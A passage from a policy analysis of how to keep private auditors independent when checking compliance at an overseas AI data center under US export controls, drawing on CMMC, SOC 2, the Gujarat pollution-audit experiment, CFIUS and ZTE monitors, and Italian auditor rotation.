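An assessor who tests a client against the client's own plan can easily miss what the plan omits. At the example site, a sample of names from the badge log would miss an engineer who maintained the servers from another country and never entered the building. The assessor should therefore also draw names from administrators' network login records.

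The problem predates the Microsoft case. Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that agencies' own reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had approved many of the services anyway.

### Private and government assessors under CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the Pentagon. Until then the Pentagon had mostly accepted contractors' own statements that they met its security requirements, as the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledged. That rule set up three levels:

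| Level | Who checks the contractor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor itself |
| 2 | The contractor itself or a private assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | Government assessors, after a private assessor has certified the contractor at Level 2 |

Canada is introducing the same split. Accredited private bodies will assess its defence suppliers at Level 2, and the defence ministry's own assessors will do so at Level 3, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026).

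The Pentagon allows only one organisation at a time to accredit private CMMC assessors, currently the non-profit Cyber AB. The regulation in eCFR's *Accreditation Body* bars the organisation's staff, directors and committee members from CMMC work for a year after they leave. This cooling-off period does not cover assessors who want a job with a contractor they have just assessed. Assessors do face a three-year ban on certifying a company that they helped to prepare, a year longer than FedRAMP's.

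The accreditor has a conflict of its own. Inside Cybersecurity reported that its original contract with the Pentagon was "no-cost", and the regulation requires the accreditor to disclose how it plans to earn income from fees, licensing and memberships. If much of that income comes from assessors, the accreditor has a financial reason to keep them in business. The Pentagon can review the accreditor's decisions and investigate alleged conflicts of interest.

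eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires assessment firms to pass background investigations of their assessment staff, a review of foreign ownership, and a government test of their own network security. At least two certified assessors must work on each case, and another who is not on the team must review the work. For six years, the firm must keep its working papers, client contracts, and a record of the organisations it has advised.

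The assessor files its planning documents and its final report directly in a Pentagon database. This is better protection than FedRAMP's new arrangement, in which the findings go through the provider. It could also expose some contractors who shop for lenient assessors, because switching firms partway through would leave a record. But a contractor could still try readiness assessments from several firms before the formal process begins.

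The Pentagon can also overrule a private assessor. Under eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, it can send its own assessors if anyone with relevant knowledge raises doubts about a contractor, and their result replaces the private certificate. The regulation ties these checks to signs of trouble and does not require random ones, so a private assessor who hides a problem well enough to raise no doubts is unlikely to be checked.

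In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised how the department authorised third-party assessors (*Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations*). The inspector general made ten recommendations and warned that a poorly run process would leave the Pentagon without assurance that its assessors were qualified.

### Why the Pentagon paused the private tier

Almost none of this is compulsory at the moment. The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began in November 2025. The second would have required private assessments widely from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July. On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for private assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The suspension was still in force when that article covered the 18 November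 congressional hearing. Self-assessments and selected government assessments continue, as McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) explained.

Cost was the main reason. The Pentagon complained of "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. At the hearing, the head of a five-person company said it would cost just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. The example site's operator could easily afford that, so cost is a weak objection for large data centers.

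A shortage of assessors would be harder to avoid. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said that the Pentagon had about 100 assessment firms and needed thousands. A shortage may make assessors more independent, since a firm with a waiting list can replace a client that leaves. But it also makes a regulator reluctant to remove a bad assessor. BIS would need far fewer firms than the Pentagon, perhaps only a handful, so losing one would matter more.

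The case against going back to self-assessment is fairly strong, although much of it comes from interested parties. A speaker in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* said government assessors might score a contractor 100 to 150 points below its own figure. The scale runs from −203 to 110, so a company that claimed a perfect score might be as low as −40. The estimate is one person's impression, and it may be skewed if the government visits contractors it already doubts. The Cyber AB, the accreditor, also calls self-assessment a failure in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, but it would lose its purpose if the Pentagon gave up on private assessors.

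Enforcement cases depend less on anyone's business interest. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related defense contractors, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The department alleged that they had ignored security requirements and submitted inaccurate self-assessments. The alleged false claims began in January 2018 and continued for more than six years.

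Some companies still want outside assessments without a government order. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the Pentagon, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin sells assessments, so the figure should be treated with some caution. But it is consistent with the earlier point that a chip supplier worried about its own liability might insist on an audit of the example site even if BIS did not.

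### SOC 2 reports and the allegations about Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company being audited chooses and pays the accounting firm, and largely decides which systems and which of five categories the report will cover. Only the security category is compulsory. A data center could therefore obtain a clean report that did not include a chip count or any check on who owned its customers.

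State boards license the accounting firms, and every three years another accounting firm reviews a sample of their work. The firm under review normally picks and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest. The AICPA bans fees that depend on the result. Unlike FedRAMP and CMMC, it sets no fixed cooling-off period between consulting for a client and examining it. A firm may do both if it avoids making management decisions for the client and meets other safeguards. No government office routinely receives the reports, and companies usually share them only with customers who promise confidentiality.

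Many companies now buy software that collects the evidence for a SOC 2 report and connects them with an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former customer of one such supplier, Delve, alleged that it supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that had never happened, drafted the auditors' conclusions, and steered nearly all its customers to a few audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

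Delve denied the allegations and called the post misleading. The company said it only supplied software, independent licensed auditors issued all the reports, and customers could bring their own auditor. It described the supposedly fake evidence as templates like those other suppliers offer.

The allegations come from an anonymous critic and don't establish what Delve did. But Delve's own description of its business includes a conflict of interest that accreditation rules can miss. An auditor that gets its clients through a software company has to please that company as well as each client. Suppose one software company sends a small audit firm 100 clients a year, and the firm makes $3,000 on each. Losing any one client would cost the firm only $3,000, but losing the software company would cost it $300,000 a year, as much as the example site's auditor would lose with its client. An audit clause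 should therefore require the auditor to disclose who introduced it to the operator and any payment between the auditor and that party.

### Proposed rules for AI auditors in California

California legislators have tried to write independence rules for the auditors of AI developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would have set conflict-of-interest rules requiring these bodies to report on their directors and donors, and could have withdrawn approval from any that lost its independence from the industry. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public record of AI auditors by requiring them to register with a state agency, and would have let people report misconduct by them. Neither bill would have stopped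 a developer from choosing the approved body or registered auditor it expected to be most lenient.

### What accreditation would add at the example site

The table compares the three established schemes on the points that matter most for an export audit.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2, private assessment | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the assessor | A2LA, then FedRAMP | The Cyber AB, with Pentagon checks on staff, ownership and networks | State licensing boards and a fellow accounting firm |
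| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The cloud provider | The contractor | The company |
| Ban on advising before assessing | Two years, same service only | Three years | No fixed period |
| How the government gets the findings | Through the provider | Directly from the assessor | It usually doesn't |
| Who can overrule the assessor | FedRAMP | Government assessors | No government office routinely does |

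Accreditation would keep out auditors who don't know how to test a network, and foreign-ownership reports would help BIS exclude a firm with a hidden Chinese parent. Both matter for the example site, because an unbiased auditor who can't find a violation can't help BIS. CMMC also gives the government a copy of the findings that the client can't edit.

None of this changes who can dismiss the auditor. FedRAMP's recognition rules and the CMMC regulation also don't limit how much of an assessor's income can come from one client. A firm that got all its income from the example site's operator could still meet the conditions on ownership and consulting.

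Accreditation could still deter false reports, because an auditor that lost it would lose all its clients at once. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance of losing all its other clients was just enough to offset what the example site's auditor would lose by reporting a violation. A 5% chance of exposure is therefore enough only if exposed auditors always lose their accreditation. If the accreditor removes only one exposed firm in five, the chance of exposure would have to be 25%. Below that, an auditor who cared only about money would not report the violation.

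BIS should therefore be wary of a scheme that has never removed an auditor. Before it accepts accredited auditors for the example site, it could ask the accreditor how many firms it has suspended or removed, why, and how long each case took. It could also ask which firms operators hire most often, and compare how many violations those firms and the other accredited firms report.

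## Appointing and paying the auditor without the operator's choice

Accreditation determines which firms may audit the example site, but the operator would still choose one of them, negotiate the fee and decide whether to hire it again. A drafter can remove each of these powers separately.

Earlier evidence suggests that letting the audited company decide whether to rehire the auditor is a bigger problem than letting it pay the auditor. New York's garages competed by being lenient even though the state fixed the price, while auditors paid by factories that had rarely chosen the arrangement reported only 8% fewer violations. The industries differ too much for a firm conclusion.

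| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-paid audit | Operator | Operator | Operator | The auditor can lose the client by reporting a violation |
| Operator pays, government controls | Operator proposes and BIS approves, or BIS chooses | Operator | BIS | The operator may still screen the candidates |
| Central pool | A lottery or a public body | All operators, through a levy | The body that runs the pool | The auditor has little reason to work hard |
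| Exporter pays | Exporter | Exporter | Exporter | The exporter wants to keep selling chips |
| Government pays | BIS | Taxpayers | BIS | BIS may not want bad news about a deal it approved |

A central pool is a fund that pays auditors in place of the companies they audit. Few industries have tried one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit firms visit each plant three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. Before a later reform, each plant hired and paid its own audit firm.

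The rules already had safeguards much like those of the security certification schemes. Audit teams needed particular science and engineering degrees, and the board recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor that filed a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

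Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They took 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed an audit and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

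- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and gave firms with more certified teams more plants.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges made back-checks, which are repeat inspections by a different party. They returned unannounced to a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
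- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution under both systems. The shares below are approximate and are calculated from their regression estimates for all pollutants combined.

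| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap: false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. The pattern of the false readings suggests that auditors were making numbers up. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of these auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An invented reading in that range meets the limit without looking suspiciously good. The new rules reduced this bunching to 39% of readings, so some of it remained.

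Some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers assigned to it than at plants under the old system. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by more honest firms volunteering for the new system. The firms evidently knew how to audit properly, and did so much more often when the plant could not replace them.

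### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Water pollution fell, while air pollution hardly changed. A few very dirty plants account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which would still rarely occur by chance.

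The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, probably because only they expected an honest report to bring a serious penalty. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator warned it of closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

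Government inspections without reliable penalties had a weaker effect. In the same project, the researchers arranged extra visits by retired regulatory staff to a random half of a larger group of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their report to the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and the board cited more than twice as many violations, but costly sanctions did not clearly increase and pollution did not clearly fall.

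The operator of the example site would likewise have little reason to change its customer checks if BIS merely filed the audit reports. BIS could say beforehand which findings would stop further chip shipments.

Plants could also get around the experiment's rules by not submitting a report. In both years, 30% of the plants with assigned auditors submitted none, as did a similar share of the other plants. The researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't report. A licence for the example site should therefore treat a missing report as a failed audit.

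### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment from a pool, and back-checks as one package and added accuracy pay a year later, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of central payment by itself. Their sample was too small to test each part separately.

They argued that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, fixed pay from a pool would leave them free to shop for a lenient one. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay without doing better audits, or return some of it to the plant as a discount. Without assignment, back-checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could gain from a reputation for leniency.

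There is some evidence on the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors drifted down during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay improved reporting, but all auditors under the new rules began receiving it at once, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately at plants that had hired them if one of their clients had recently been back-checked.

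Nobody has tested whether the central pool works on its own. If BIS can copy only part of the package, random assignment and back-checks are probably the better choice, because an auditor whom the operator can't choose or dismiss has much less reason to please it, even if the operator pays the auditor directly.

### What Gujarat did with the results

In 2010, before the experiment had finished, a dyestuff manufacturers' association asked the Gujarat High Court to scrap the state's audits, partly because the board was ignoring the reports. The court refused and ordered the board to use the reports, according to TaxGuru.

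In 2015 the board adopted much of the reform. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required random assignment and checks on auditors' work. Software now randomly assigns an auditor to each plant, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials decide who audits whom. Removing officials' choice also matters, since a regulator under political pressure could send a lenient auditor to a favored company.

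Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by the research funder, also describes a predetermined fee and random allocation. Neither it nor J-PAL mentions a permanent central pool or a bonus for accuracy, so Gujarat seems to have adopted random assignment and a fixed price more fully than the rest of the package. Random assignment continued for at least some years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the board would allot auditors "through randomization" that year despite the pandemic.

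India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), concluded that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated", partly because the board had not challenged the auditors and the public could not see the audit reports. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites for 2017 to 2019. Only six reports worked out a site's total emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Some chimney readings in the audits did not match the board's own inspection reports or the readings of continuous monitors.

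State officials replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, so auditors did not need total emissions to judge compliance. CAG also looked at refineries, power stations and cement works, whereas most plants in the experiment were textile factories. CAG did not test whether auditors were lenient, so its findings don't contradict the experiment. But the mismatched readings are the kind of problem that back-checks should expose, and the board apparently did little about them. The board had 105 of its 513 posts vacant.

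India's environment ministry has since put random assignment into national rules, along with registration and a code of conduct for auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that an unclear division of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Gujarat's experience suggests that this concern about what happens after auditors are assigned is justified.

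### Foreign-investment monitors and the TikTok agreement

The United States can already make some companies pay for an outside check that the government controls. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national-security risks. It can allow a purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and may require them to hire an outside monitor or auditor. The companies typically propose candidates and pay the one that the government accepts.

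In 2018, Congress tightened these arrangements by requiring CFIUS to ensure that any outside body monitoring an agreement owes no fiduciary duty to the companies, meaning no legal obligation to put their interests first. This makes it harder for a monitor to treat the company as a client to protect, but the monitor still has an interest in its next appointment, which may depend on companies proposing its name.

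CFIUS keeps most agreements confidential, so the best-documented example is one that never took effect. A draft that TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, negotiated with CFIUS in 2022 later became public in a court case. It called for a monitor, an auditor, a cybersecurity auditor and an inspector of TikTok's source code. The companies would have paid, and the government would have had a say over each appointment and received the findings.

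Government officials rejected the draft because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that anyone could check whether it had. TikTok had about two billion lines of code, and the government said that Oracle, the American cloud company due to review them, would need about three years. In December 2024 a federal appeals court accepted the government's judgment. The monitors were never appointed, and their independence would not have made so much code easier to review.

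When TikTok's US business moved into a new joint venture in January 2026, Oracle became the "trusted security partner", responsible for auditing compliance with the venture's national security terms. Oracle also owns 15% of the venture and stores its data. It may do the work well, but it would lose money as both an investor and a supplier if its audit stopped the business. By contrast, BIS would not accept a lab with a financial stake in the transaction to test chips bound for China.

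Who can dismiss the auditor matters as much as who appoints it. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed an $8.5 million penalty against an unnamed company whose majority shareholders had removed all its independent directors, leaving the post of security director vacant and the company's government security committee unable to function. That case involved directors, but an operator could defeat an approval clause in the same way by dismissing its auditor. The licence for the example site should allow only BIS to dismiss the auditor, and should treat the chips as in breach if the operator locks the auditor out or stops paying.

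### The compliance coordinators at ZTE

BIS has imposed closer supervision on companies that broke its rules. In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran, and its settlement included audits and an outside monitor. ZTE also told BIS that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials.

When BIS asked for the records in early 2018, ZTE admitted for the first time that it had not sent most of the promised reprimands and had paid bonuses it claimed to have cut. BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which soon had to stop its main operations.

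To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June 2018 to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, and pay for a team of special compliance coordinators for ten years. BIS selects the team, which answers to BIS. BIS chose Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, to lead it. On paper, this removes the auditor's main reason to please the company, because ZTE can't choose the coordinator or replace one who reports a violation.

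BIS has not published the coordinators' reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the coordinators found violations that a monitor chosen by ZTE would have missed. Officials made the one clear discovery, the false claim about discipline, by asking for documents. A monitor that answers to the government may also have the opposite bias from an operator's auditor, since it can justify its fees by finding more to investigate. BIS could limit this bias by fixing the fee in advance and paying separately for extra work it approves.

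ZTE accepted these terms because it could not run its business without American parts. The operator of the example site is in a similar position before its 35,000 accelerators arrive. Once they are installed, BIS can still threaten future supplies, but it has less to offer in return for a stricter audit. BIS should therefore settle the auditor's appointment before it issues the licence.

### A levy per chip

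A central pool for data centers could draw its money from a levy on each chip. Duflo and colleagues proposed much the same for Gujarat, where the board already charged plants fees. Their 20% back-check rate cost about $180 per plant a year, roughly a fifth of the audit fee. If the same proportion held at the example site, the yearly bill would be:

| Item | Cost per year | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
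| Audit | $1,000,000 | $28.57 |
| Back-checks | $200,000 | $5.71 |
| Running the pool (assumed) | $50,000 | $1.43 |
| Total | $1,250,000 | $35.71 |

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 35,000 accelerators would earn about $613 million a year if customers rented them all the time. The levy would be 0.2% of that revenue, or 0.4% of the lower revenue if half the accelerators stood idle. If a thorough audit cost twice as much as assumed, as an honest one nearly did in Gujarat, the levy would still be under 1% of revenue, so cost is a weak objection to a pool for sites of this size.

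A small site with 1,000 accelerators would contribute less than $36,000, which would not pay for tracing its customers. The pool could charge every site a minimum or have large sites subsidise small ones. A subsidy is fairer to small operators but gives large ones a reason to lobby for cheaper audits.

BIS should base the levy on the exporter's shipping records, because operators who reported their own chip counts could pay less by leaving chips out. It should also collect several years of the levy before shipment, so that an operator can't stop paying into the pool after a bad audit report. Five years would come to about $179 per accelerator.

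The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for handling a licence application, and money that a federal agency receives normally goes to the Treasury unless Congress says otherwise. An operator could challenge payments into a BIS-run pool as a disguised application fee. A private trustee might avoid part of the problem by holding the money and paying auditors on BIS's instructions, but clear authority from Congress would be safer.

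### What assignment changes for the auditor

Under random assignment, the example site's auditor could lose a lot by reporting falsely, and it no longer loses $1.5 million in future client profit by reporting honestly, as long as the pool keeps giving it work.

Suppose the pool covers ten sites like the example site and five firms share them equally. Each firm audits two sites and makes $600,000 a year, or $3 million over five years. A firm that BIS expels for a false report risks losing that $3 million. A firm that cared only about money would then report honestly even if the chance of exposure were small, because it would gain nothing by lying.

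The pool protects the auditor from losing money by being honest, but it does little to stop a rich operator from paying the auditor to lie. With a 5% chance of exposure, a bribe of just over $150,000 would outweigh the auditor's expected loss. At 30%, it would take $900,000. The operator could easily cover either with the $53 million a year from the hidden Chinese customer. Assignment does make a bribe harder to arrange, because the operator has to approach a firm that it did not choose and may not know.

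An operator could also bribe an auditor with a consulting contract after the audit, which FedRAMP's rules do not prohibit. The pool's rules should therefore bar auditors from working for an operator for some years both before and after auditing it.

### Drawing from a short list

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. BIS might find only five that have the technical skill, staff with security clearance, and no disqualifying ties to the operator or its suppliers. A lottery would still work with five firms, but the operator could more easily get to know them all.

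If a rule disqualifies any firm that has advised the operator, the operator could also remove strict firms from the draw by hiring them. Suppose one of the five firms on the list is lenient, so the operator has a 20% chance of drawing it. If the operator gives small consulting contracts to two of the strict firms, the chance rises to 33%, and with contracts for all four it rises to 100%. The operator would not have to break any rule to do this. BIS could close this gap by requiring operators to get its permission before they buy anything from a firm on the list.

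A right to object to the assigned auditor creates the same problem. An operator may have a good reason to object, for example if the firm also works for a competitor. But if the operator can reject two strict firms without giving a reason, it has the same 33% chance. BIS should decide each objection on its merits and record which firms each operator tries to avoid, since those firms would be good choices for back-checks.

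With only three suitable firms, a lottery adds little, and losing one firm could disrupt the whole scheme. BIS might then do better to choose the auditor directly, as it did at ZTE, and publish its reasons. Or it could enlarge the market by hiring specialists for different parts of the audit, so that a firm that counts servers and tests locks would not also need to know how to trace a company's owners across several countries.

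Drawing a new firm every year would waste much of what the last one had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a site with 35,000 accelerators.

### Giving an assigned auditor a reason to work hard

Assigning auditors to operators removes the auditors' fear of losing a client, but it also means they can't win clients by doing better work. With a flat fee, a firm that spends two days on ownership records makes more profit than one that spends two weeks. Lucas made a similar objection to the Dodd-Frank plan to assign credit raters.

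Gujarat's accuracy bonus addressed this problem, but it would need changes for data centers. BIS could not sensibly rank five firms into quarters on a handful of back-checks, so it would do better to set a fixed standard and pay a bonus to every firm that meets it. The bonus should depend on agreement with the back-check and not on the number of violations found, because otherwise an auditor would gain by reporting trivial faults or accusing an honest operator.

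Paying a bonus when an audit agrees with a back-check also rewards two firms that miss the same thing. If neither looks beyond the first layer of a customer's ownership, they will agree and both earn the bonus. BIS would need to give the back-checker more time for the hardest claims, and sometimes evidence that the auditor did not have.

BIS could also test auditors by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues describe a proposal by the economist David Rahman, who gave the example of an employer secretly adding $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. At the example site, BIS could add ten serial numbers of chips that never went there to the shipping list it gives the auditor. An auditor who checked the whole list against the chips on site would report ten missing, while one who copied the list would report a full count. This test would cost almost nothing and would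 not require the operator's help, but it would only catch lazy counting. Planting a false customer with a hidden Chinese parent would test the harder work of tracing ownership, but BIS would have to deceive the operator inside another country, and the host government might object.

### Secrets and host governments

An auditor learns where the site's defenses are weak and who its customers are. If several firms from the pool audit the site over the years, more outsiders will know this. An operator whose customers include banks or government ministries could fairly object. BIS could reduce the risk by limiting how many of each firm's staff see customer records, letting them read those records only on site, and banning the firm from using the records for any other work.

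The Enron case is a reason to send BIS the auditor's evidence as the auditor collects it rather than keep it all on site, but some countries restrict the export of customer data. As a compromise, the auditor could leave a sealed copy of the customer records with the host country's regulator and send BIS a hash, a short code computed from the files. BIS could detect later changes to the files because the hash would no longer match, but it would still need the host country's permission to read them.

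The host government may also refuse to let the United States decide who enters a building in its territory. BIS can refuse to license chips, but it can't order a data center in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur to admit an auditor. A host that wants the chips may accept a joint list of firms from which the auditor is drawn. Either government could reject a firm before it joins the list, but neither could change the result of a draw. The licence would need to set a minimum number of firms, say three, and halt shipments if the list falls below it. Otherwise, a host government could reject every firm except the one the operator wanted.

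## Limiting how long one auditor serves

If the host government refuses a lottery and Congress never authorises a pool, the operator of the example site will keep choosing its own auditor, but a drafter can still limit how long that auditor serves. Firm rotation requires the operator to change audit firms after a fixed number of years. Partner rotation replaces only the person in charge of the audit, and the firm keeps the client.

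Under either rule, an auditor with few years left has little future profit to protect, so it has less reason to hide a violation. But each change brings in people who don't yet know the site and will probably be worse at finding problems for a while.

### How a fixed term changes the profit at stake

The example site's auditor stands to lose $1.5 million by reporting a violation if it has five more years to serve, but only $300,000 if the rules allow it one more year. By the same formula as before, with a 5% chance that someone exposes a false report, the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest falls from $30 million to $6 million.

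| Years the auditor can still serve | Profit at stake | Penalty needed, 5% chance of exposure | Penalty needed, 30% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5 million | $30 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $0.9 million | $18 million | $3 million |
| 1 | $0.3 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| 0 | None | None | None |

The zero in the last row covers only the audit fee. If the operator promised the auditor consulting work afterwards, at the $2 million a year assumed earlier, the auditor would again have $3 million at stake over five years. A term limit therefore needs the same ban on later work that a central pool needs.

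Changing auditors may also make it more likely that an auditor that kept quiet is caught, because the new firm will look at what the old one accepted. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) discuss this as the "embarrassment effect" in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*. However, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, describes a model in which rotation makes this less likely.

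A term limit has the least effect early in a long term. An auditor that expects to serve nine years still has eight years of audit profit, or $2.4 million, to lose after its first report. BIS could address this by forbidding the operator to dismiss the auditor before the term ends. The auditor would then have no audit profit to lose at that site in any year, because the operator could neither dismiss nor rehire it.

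### Italy's nine-year limit

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, and by the mid-1980s the rule covered all listed companies. Until 2006 an auditor served a three-year term that the company could renew twice, so the auditor depended on the client for reappointment during the first two terms but not the third. Cameran and colleagues used this to test whether auditors become stricter when they can't be reappointed, examining 1,184 annual accounts of 171 companies from 1985 to 2004.

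Their yardstick was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's working capital that its sales don't explain. Working capital here is roughly stock and unpaid customer bills, minus what the company owes its suppliers. With WC for working capital and S for sales, the abnormal part in year t is

WC(t) − [WC(t−1) / S(t−1)] × S(t).

Suppose a company had working capital of €20 million on sales of €100 million, and sales then rose to €110 million. The formula predicts working capital of €22 million. If the accounts show €27 million, €5 million is unexplained. Managers may have booked sales early to make profits look higher, or a large customer may have paid late.

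Abnormal accruals were lower in the auditor's last three years than in its first three by 1.2% of sales, so the accounts had become more cautious. The auditor may have become stricter because it had no future business with the company to lose, or because it had learned how the company works. Horton and colleagues point out that the data can't show which explanation is right. BIS should want short terms if it is the first and long terms if it is the second.

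Italy's disciplinary record suggests that auditors do better work as they learn about a client. Between 1992 and 2004, 58% of the suspensions that the country's stock-market regulator imposed on audit partners concerned the first three years with a client. Only 39% of the accounts in the sample came from those years, so if the sample is typical, the regulator faulted new auditors disproportionately often.

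*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examined audit fees and hours in Italy. Outgoing auditors didn't cut their effort, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Incoming auditors charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees later. Companies' reported earnings were also less reliable in the three years after a change. The study concluded that Italy's experience doesn't support mandatory rotation.

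At the example site, those figures would cut the new auditor's first-year fee from $1 million to $840,000 and raise its costs from $700,000 to about $819,000, reducing its profit from $300,000 to $21,000. Like any auditor that bids low for the first year, it would then depend on being kept on during the years when it knows the site least. Since 2006, Italy has required companies to keep an auditor for a single nine-year term, which removes much of that pressure.

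### Changing the partner but not the firm

In 2006, Italy added a requirement that audit partners rotate after six years. Horton and colleagues studied 1,100 annual accounts from 2006 to 2012, covering 150 changes of partner, 76 of which came with a change of firm. Three measures of abnormal accounting were between 26% and 36% lower after a change of partner. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Investors seemed to agree, since share prices followed reported earnings more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm.

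Firm rotation may still be worth its cost, because partner rotation in Italy may be effective because partners know that a rival firm will eventually see their files. Horton and colleagues couldn't rule this out, since Italy has never had partner rotation alone.

The United States requires companies to change their lead audit partner but not their audit firm. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the lead partner must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality neither declined over the partner's five years nor improved when a new partner arrived. They suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline, or that US oversight may be strong enough without the rule.

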